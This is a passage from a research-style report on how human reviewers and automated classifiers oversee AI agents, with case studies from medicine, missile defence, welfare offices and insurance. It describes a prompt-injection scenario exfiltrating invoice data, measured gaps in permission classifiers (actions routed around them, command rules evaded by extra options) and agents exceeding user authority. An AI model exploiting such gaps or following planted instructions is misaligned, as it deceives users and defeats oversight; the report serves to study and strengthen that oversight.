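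Bainbridge observed that operators who don't use their skills lose both physical ability and the working knowledge that lets them diagnose a fault quickly. The first operators of an automated plant may cope because they used to run it by hand, but their successors never had that experience. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

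She also saw a problem with asking people to check a computer's decisions. If the computer was installed because it decides better or faster than the operator, the operator can't check its decisions in real time by working them out independently. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and may lack the knowledge to do even that.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval, so if tired reviewers approve confident summaries and simple-looking plans, training may produce more such summaries and plans. The agents would then become easier to approve without becoming safer, and reviewers would scrutinise them even less. Mitchell and colleagues predict that this could happen but do not show that it has.

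Evidence of skill loss is growing but indirect. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so changes in workload or patients could explain some of the fall. The doctors were also using AI as an aid in their own work, and someone who only approves an agent's work might lose skill faster.

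Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent carries out a sequence of actions that the person must follow and authorise. This makes adaptation harder but not impossible. For the association, the practical danger is that in five years nobody on the committee will have assessed a hardship application without the agent.

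### What a high approval rate shows

All these causes tend to raise the approval rate, so it is tempting to treat a high rate as proof of rubber-stamping. But the approval rate combines three quantities:

approval rate = 1 − p × catch rate − (1 − p) × false-veto rate,

where p is again the share of proposals that are harmful. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposals are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the harmful proposals.

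The United States' Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on government requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists, usually after hearing only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012, it refused about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

In 2013, Reggie Walton, presiding judge of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the published approval figures counted only final applications. The government first submits a draft, which the court's lawyers examine and question. If a judge seems likely to refuse, the government can add information, accept narrower powers or withdraw the request, so the weakest requests may never reach a ruling. From July to September 2013, the court found that 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes after its questions or actions.

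This can greatly distort an approval rate. Suppose an agency drafts 100 requests, of which 20 are flawed. After questions from the court, the agency withdraws 15 of the flawed requests and fixes 4, which the court then approves. The court refuses the remaining one. The official record shows 84 approvals out of 85 rulings, or nearly 99%, although the court dealt with every flawed request.

Still, Walton's figure shows that the court changed many requests, not that it caught most of the bad ones. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four. Its judges could question the government's claims but had little chance of noticing missing facts.

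The association should therefore log the agent's first draft of each proposal and any questions, changes and withdrawals, as well as the final vote. Otherwise, a committee member who gets the agent to correct ten bad grants before the vote will look the same as one who approves ten without reading them.

Even a complete log can't show what share of harmful proposals reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many they missed. Measuring that share requires giving reviewers some proposals already known to be harmful. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review internal agents at the leading AI companies. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

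## Designs that make an approval a real decision

Each cause of rubber-stamping calls for its own remedies, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

### Harm that no single step reveals

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A note from one supplier contains planted instructions, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the agent is allowed to send email and the auditor is an approved recipient, but approving it would disclose the raw invoice rows, which the user wanted to withhold.

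Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use this example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They call it a cumulative authorization failure, because the user permits each step but has forbidden the result. They tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 proposals, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

- The plain prompt briefly describes the action.
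- The detailed prompt adds the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient.
- The full log adds the user's original instruction and everything the agent has done, in time order.
- The consequence screen has the same facts as the full log, but states their combined effect just above the buttons ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") and links it to the log entries behind it. It leaves the reviewer to judge whether that breaks the instruction.

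| Screen | Harmful proposals approved | Acceptable proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with more evidence refused more proposals, both harmful and acceptable, but they also got better at telling the two apart. In the previous section's model of overlapping impressions, the gap between them widens from about 1.3 standard deviations with the plain prompt to about 1.8 with the consequence screen.

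Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful proposals with the full log and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals with each screen, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain the whole chain.

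The extra evidence slows reviewers down and leads them to refuse more good proposals. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals a month, 20 of them harmful, replacing the plain prompt with the consequence screen would stop about 6 more harmful actions a month if the rates in the table held. Reviewers would also refuse about 57 more acceptable proposals and spend almost five more hours reviewing. Even ignoring the added time, the change is worthwhile only if a harmful action does more than nine times as much damage as a mistaken refusal. The rates would probably be worse in practice, because half the proposals in the experiment were harmful and people miss more when harm is rare. The association could reserve the consequence screen for large grants and for anything that sends members' data outside.

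A person or a program also has to write the statement of consequences. Hossain and colleagues use software that records each tool call and tracks where every file came from. A new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it, so report.csv keeps the label "raw invoice rows" wherever it goes. The software then compares the proposed action with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

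In a separate test without human reviewers, the software detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). It caught 86% of the cumulative violations, but only 20% when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps, and 64% when part of the record was missing. If the software misses a link, the reviewer gets a confident summary that omits the harm. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice.

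The same software can also block actions. With blocking on, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. When software can trace harm this well, blocking the action is probably better than asking a person. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the "unknown" cases, with a note of what evidence is missing.

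### Easier checking and false confidence

A clearer screen can make reviewers more confident without making them better at finding errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge the finished work of a web-browsing agent. Half its answers were wrong. Each person judged four answers using the agent's ordinary log and four using a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

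When participants spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the log. Their accuracy was 77.1% with the new screen and 72.9% with the log, a difference of only two decisions out of 48. The published averages imply that both decisions were about correct answers. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the new screen and the same number with the log. But when they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the log.

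One likely reason is that the new screen put a green tick beside every requirement the agent reported meeting, including those it had not met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks encouraged people to trust wrong answers. Hossain's software avoids this by relying on recorded actions instead of the agent's account. Grunde-McLaughlin's study had only 12 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but designers clearly can't take reviewers' confidence as a sign that a new screen works.

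Reviewers can also work hard on checks that could never reveal the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often on some tasks than others. The association could help by naming the decisive check for each kind of action. For a rent grant, the screen could show the account number on the landlord's demand next to the one the agent intends to pay.

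Another option is to show the approver an action's actual effects before making them permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval for coding agents in a system that can roll back any command the approver blocks. This suits changes to files or a membership database, but not bank payments or emails, because other people receive those at once.

### An automated check before the human

The automated check in Claude Code, called auto mode, shows how software can sort actions before a person sees them. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, each action goes through these steps:

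1. Standing rules apply first.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without a further check.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, which here is a second language model.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for another way to do the job.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two passes. The first is quick, leans towards blocking, and outputs only a yes or a no. If it flags an action, the model runs a second pass in which it generates reasoning before giving a decision.

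The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. The disadvantage is that the classifier lacks some of the facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier's input may not show whose job it is.

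Anthropic's settings guide says that "hard deny" rules block an action even when the user has asked for it. By default, these rules cover sending private data outside. The user can lift a "soft deny" block by describing the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

An organisation can also require human approval for specific commands, but the rule has to match the way the agent writes them. For example, a rule for commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, misses the same command when it has an extra option between "git" and "push".

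After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. This safeguard works only if someone is there to answer. Otherwise, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working and can try something else.

Anthropic first tested auto mode on its own employees' work. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent going too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

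*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested consent directly with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests that make the goal clear but leave open which things the agent may touch. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authority got through. More than a third of all the actions never reached the classifier meant to block unauthorised ones, because the agent made its changes by editing project files. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the classifier blocked a slightly smaller share of the unauthorised ones (29.7%) than of the authorised ones (31.9%).

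These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The results show that a check can perform well on ordinary work and still be useless when the instruction is vague.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's check missed 54% of unauthorised actions and blocked 37% of authorised ones. OpenAI's Codex missed 93% and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80%. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

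Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could change, for example, only files in the development area that belong to a named user and project. They put the same actions through the checks again. The table shows the results for Claude Code.

| Test of auto mode | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' own work | 17% | 0.4% |
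| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 67% | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues, same actions with limits stated | 8% | 2% |

The 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the check does not always give the same answer. On three occasions, it missed 13 (54%), 10 (42%) and 16 (67%) of the same 24 unauthorised actions. This variation is too small to explain the drop to 8%, or two actions out of 24. When they started the tasks afresh with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

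The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget things, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial instructions. Even so, specific instructions would probably help the association reduce mistakes by the agent and by any software that checks it. "Delete posts in the classifieds section that are more than two years old, except pinned ones" takes a few seconds longer to write than "Clear out the old posts", but it gives both of them definite criteria to apply.

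Stating the limits did not fix everything. Codex rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A designer who wants a limit to hold has to make the software enforce it whatever the risk score.

An automated check could also pass suspicious actions to a person instead of blocking them. Anthropic's quick first pass missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 proposed actions were harmful, the reviewer would see about 102 actions, 19 of them harmful. This raises the share of harmful actions the reviewer sees from 2% to 18%, which should partly offset the tendency to miss rare problems. Reducing the number of requests may not be enough on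 its own, since Yan found no improvement when a language model filtered them.

Whether a person should take over at that point depends on whether the instruction already settles the matter. Reviewers who did as well as Hossain's volunteers did with the consequence screen would stop about 14 of the 19 harmful actions and refuse 12 acceptable ones. Anthropic's second pass would leave about 17 harmful actions blocked and refuse only 4 acceptable ones. These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a person adds little when the instruction settles the matter. When the instruction leaves something open, the person who gave it has information that the software lacks.

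### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

Better information does not help a reviewer who approves without thinking about it. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person reason. Doctors and pilots already use such steps. Both use checklists, and medicine also has a rule that the doctor must consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of showing people an AI system's suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion and could then revise their choice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did.

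In *To Trust or to Think*, participants least liked the designs that helped them most. The benefit went disproportionately to people who enjoy demanding thinking, so the reviewers who most need the help may get the least from it. The study's task was also much simpler than supervising an agent over many steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

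A reviewer who decides before seeing the agent's answer can't be anchored by it, but has to repeat part of the agent's work. If a hardship application takes ten minutes to assess, assessing all 40 takes nearly seven hours. The committee could instead spend 40 minutes assessing four applications, chosen at random, before seeing the agent's ranking. This would keep its members in practice and show how often they disagree with the agent when it hasn't influenced them.

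The wording of an approval request can also make reviewers think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking them, at high-stakes moments, what assumption the approval rests on or what evidence would change their minds. They did not test this on people supervising agents. If the question appears on every approval, reviewers will presumably learn to paste in the same answer, so it should appear only where somebody will read the reply.

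Changing how a prompt looks has better support. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, who tracked how attention to computer warnings fades, also tested warnings whose appearance kept changing. Attention to these faded more slowly, and in the three-week field experiment people continued to heed them much more than the standard warnings. However, the warnings appeared far less often than an agent's requests can, and people can notice a prompt without understanding it.

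### Shorter queues and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues also propose compulsory breaks, shifts, and moving people between tasks. In Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, someone with a capacity of 25 actions who faces 75 in a row stops about 67% of the dangerous ones, assuming these are spread evenly through the queue. Three reviewers who take 25 each stop all of them. The model overstates the benefit because it assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

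A limit on queue length also needs a rule for proposals that exceed it. At an approval point, the extra proposals can wait for the next person. At a veto point, they would go ahead unseen, so the software should pause their countdown or stop the agent from announcing more. The association could limit a moderator to 25 proposals in an evening and have the agent hold the rest until someone else logs in.

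Mitchell and colleagues would also remove the targets and personal stakes that discourage reviewers from refusing. A committee member whose project is waiting for the agent's budget should leave that decision to a colleague.

### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

Unlike these remedies, a seeded test shows whether a particular reviewer is any good. It places a deliberately flawed proposal in the queue and records whether the reviewer stops it. Pistillo and colleagues give two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray pictures that airport screeners examine. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester already knows but the laboratory does not.

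For AI agents, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, and measuring how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Software checks are already tested this way. Anthropic had Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and used the successful ones to improve auto mode. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

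The number of planted flaws, or seeds, depends on what the organisation wants to distinguish. Suppose it wants to tell a reviewer who catches 15% of harmful proposals, close to the rate among Anthropic's testers, from one who catches 50%. It plants n seeds and passes anyone who catches at least k. If the reviewer catches each seed independently with probability p, then

chance of passing = sum, from i = k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

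where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i seeds out of n.

| Seeds | Pass mark | 15% reviewer passes | 50% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 16% | 19% |
| 10 | 4 | 5% | 17% |
| 18 | 6 | 4% | 5% |
| 30 | 10 | 1% | 2% |

Eighteen seeds is the smallest number that keeps both error rates below 5%. Detecting a smaller difference with the same reliability takes many more, about 265 to tell a 40% catch rate from a 50% one.

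If one proposal in 45 were a seed, a moderator who reviews 200 proposals a week could see 18 seeds in about a month. A committee member who reviews 40 grants a month would need nine months at two seeds a month. Pooling the members' results would be faster, but it would measure the committee's average and could hide one member who approves everything.

The association should also report a false-veto rate with the score. It can estimate this rate by having a second person re-examine a sample of refusals and approvals. It should plant several kinds of flaw, because a moderator may spot a grant to a non-member at once and still miss ten small grants that lead to the same bank account. Testing with 18 seeds of the first kind would not measure how well the moderator catches the second.

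Planted requests have to be safe to approve, as the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were. The association's payment software would have to recognise a planted grant and cancel it after approval, without giving the reviewer any sign beforehand that it was planted.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Some of that suspicion is useful to an organisation that wants careful reviewers, because reviewers who know the next proposal might be a seed have a reason to read it. Seeding also makes harmful proposals more common. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, adding 30 harmful seeds raises the harmful share from 2% to nearly 5%.

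Mitchell and colleagues note that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve their score instead of their judgement. They suggest responding to missed seeds with a break, a change of task or more training. This approach matters particularly for volunteer moderators, who can leave if the association uses the results to embarrass them.

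## What medicine, missile defence, welfare offices and courts show

Few organisations have run seeded tests on the people who supervise AI agents, but people in other jobs have accepted and overridden computer recommendations for decades. Many of their decisions are on record and, unlike those in most of the experiments described so far, had real consequences.

### Drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and kidney function. If it finds a possible problem, it shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. Here the person proposes an action and the software flags problems, whereas with an agent it is usually the other way round. But the doctor faces the same choice as someone reviewing a suspicious action that an agent's software has escalated. The alert has no countdown,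 but it interrupts someone who is usually busy.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists and doctors then re-examined samples of the overrides and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. For allergy alerts the figure was never below 63.4%, but for drug interactions it ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of this spread comes from differences in the criteria reviewers used. In two studies covering the same three years, reviewers judged 12% of interaction overrides appropriate in one and 68.2% in the other.

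An override rate therefore says little about how many justified warnings doctors heed. If o is the share of alerts they override and a is the share of those overrides that were appropriate, then

highest possible catch rate = (1 − o) ÷ (1 − o × a).

This is a maximum because it assumes that every alert a doctor accepted was justified. Both numbers come from three studies. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in American primary care. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about patients' kidney function. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital.

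| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, primary care | 60% | 68.2% | 68% |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 28% |
| Very severe interactions, teaching hospital | 88.2% | 96.8% | 81% |

The first row covers only the 62 doctors who overrode alerts most often. They may have had the best catch rate, because nearly all of their alerts were needless. The last row is the weakest evidence, since an override counted as appropriate whenever a pharmacist reviewed it and made no recommendation.

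Doctors also seem to override alerts more often when they receive more of them. In the kidney study, the 40 doctors who received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest. This looks like habituation, although those doctors may also have had more patients whose kidney disease was stable and under control. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

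The obvious remedy is to remove the alerts that nobody needs, but a lower override rate afterwards won't by itself show that doctors have become more careful. At the teaching hospital, one pairing of two blood thinners produced 49.8% of all alerts. If doctors overrode all of those, deleting that rule would cut the override rate from 88% to 76% with no change in how doctors handled the rest. A hospital that removes alerts should therefore check whether doctors heed more of the justified ones.

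There is some evidence that doctors accept more alerts when the alerts are sorted by severity. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same interaction database. One sorted its alerts into tiers and did not interrupt doctors for the mildest. Its doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts, against 10% at the other hospital. They also accepted all of the most severe alerts, against 34%, but the software did not let them override those. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

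Making an override harder can also cause harm. Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly gave some clinicians a near-absolute block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these blocks, compared with 13.5% of the ordinary warnings. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

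The easiest lesson to apply to an agent is to record approvals and refusals for each trigger. If the association's committee has approved 300 escalations in a row under "new bank account", it should narrow that trigger before asking its members to concentrate harder. But it should keep a trigger that guards against a rare disaster, even if nobody has refused anything under it.

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts, and the reason they chose most often was "will monitor as recommended". Software that accepts this reason could also create a follow-up task for the promised monitoring. It could do the same when a committee member approves a grant and intends to see the lease later.

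### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, can run with either an approval point or a veto point. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years, traces the logic of the automatic mode to an earlier American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many other objects in the sky.

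During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The software classified it as a missile that homes in on radar, apparently heading straight for the battery. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply, and fired.

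The battery's crew did check, but none of the checks available to them would have corrected the mistake. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its own crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second method of identification. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The software's definition of this missile type was very broad because it covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

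After that, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This turned a veto point into a rough approval point. Then the radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. But the units below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

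The improvised approval point failed because one command did two things, and designers of agents can easily repeat this mistake. Suppose the association's committee switches off payments while it investigates a suspected fraud, and 30 grants are left waiting. A member who switches payments back on may only mean to restore the service, but this also authorises the software to pay all 30. The switch should restore the agent's access and leave each waiting grant to be approved separately.

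Official inquiries disagreed on how much to blame the operators. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight, because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also criticised the training, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes its view that the system was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

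According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, American Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The units also mistakenly fired on friendly aircraft twice, which is roughly once per 20,000 sorties but 18% of the 11 times they fired. The board judged the defence against missiles a substantial success, but found the largely automatic procedure poorly suited to a sky so full of friendly aircraft and recommended more operator oversight and control.

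Hawley doubts that adding an operator is enough. In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the rules require human control. He wants crews to practise on hard and ambiguous cases and to learn when to trust the system. The Army changed its training after 2003, but he reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not go as scripted. More than 20 years later, the US Navy shot down one of its own jets. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators again cited rushed training and failed equipment.

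Organisations can also overcorrect. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the rule more or less removed Patriot from the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done.

Letting the system act alone against fast missiles but requiring approval for everything else would not have saved either aircraft, because in both cases the software had misclassified the target. Any rule that sorts actions by type has this weakness when the agent does the sorting. If the association lets its agent delete spam unsupervised but requires approval to remove a complaint, a complaint that the agent mistakes for spam will never reach a moderator. To catch such mistakes, somebody has to review a sample of the actions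 that the rule allowed without approval.

### Disputed reports from Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Israel's use of a system called Lavender in its war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had widely adopted its output after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

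The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its output is not a list of people whom the army may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack meets the requirements of international law.

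Settling the matter would require records of how many targets analysts rejected and what evidence they consulted before deciding, and nobody outside the military has published these. But if the officers described the check correctly, its length was only part of the problem. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the system has picked out a woman by mistake, but it can't reveal that the system has picked out the wrong man, however long the analyst takes.

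### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups. It used 24 pieces of information about each person, some from registration and the rest from an interview in which a clerk matched the person's answers to options on a list. The first group needed little help, and the second, about two thirds of the total, got most of the resources. The third, about a third, included many people with chronic illness, disabilities or addiction, and in practice the centres offered them very little.

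The system proposed a group, and the clerk could accept or refuse it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, reports that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. The figure comes from "some early statistics", so it may not hold for the later years of the scheme. Clerks had no fixed deadline, but they mostly lacked time to consider cases in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

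Other evidence suggests that the system was not usually right, even though it was so rarely overridden. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (*Are the algorithms misleading?*, 2021) found that the system's data were unreliable, and that its designers had misapplied the psychological model behind it and fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to results. Poland's state auditor found the scheme ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

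Many offices distrusted the tool, yet their staff accepted nearly everything it produced. An organisation that relies on overrides to learn about its agent's faults could therefore miss them for years. It would do better to ask reviewers directly whether the agent's proposals are any good, without asking them to defend a decision in a particular case.

The override rate also leaves out what clerks did before the score appeared. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. A third group adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected. Clerks had to match an answer about obstacles to work with one of 22 options, so they could influence the score without pressing "refuse". This may have helped some people, but it left no record that the clerk disagreed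 with the system.

Pressure from outside the job centres eventually stopped the scheme. A campaign group, the Panoptykon Foundation, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The human rights commissioner took the profiling to the Constitutional Court. It ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use, and the ruling did not depend on whether clerks had exercised any judgement. The government then moved to abolish the scheme by December 2019.

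### Insurance denials signed in bulk

American health insurers often need a doctor's signature to refuse a claim on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to compare the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. The software passed mismatches to a company doctor, who signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 10,000 hours if they had spent two minutes on each claim.

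Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures and does not use AI. It also said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Patients can still be left with the bill, and in July 2023 some of them sued. A separate lawsuit accuses UnitedHealth of using an algorithm, nH Predict, to cut short older patients' stays in nursing homes. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care and that doctors make the coverage decisions. In early 2025, judges allowed parts of both cases to go ahead without deciding whether the accusations were true.

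The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against these denials. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean 90% of all denials were wrong. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, appeals overturned fewer than one denial in 500, regardless of how many were wrong. ProPublica reported that Cigna had estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

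In these cases the doctors were approving refusals, and a careless approval saved the insurer money. The association's committee checks large grants before the agent pays them, but nobody has to check an application that the agent turns down. Wrongly rejecting a member costs the fund nothing, and the member may not complain. The committee should therefore require approval for rejections too, or at least have a person re-examine a random sample of them.

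### Judges who override too much

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. The hearing often lasts only a few minutes. Many courts give the judge a risk score based on things like the defendant's age, criminal record and missed court dates. The score comes with a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore.

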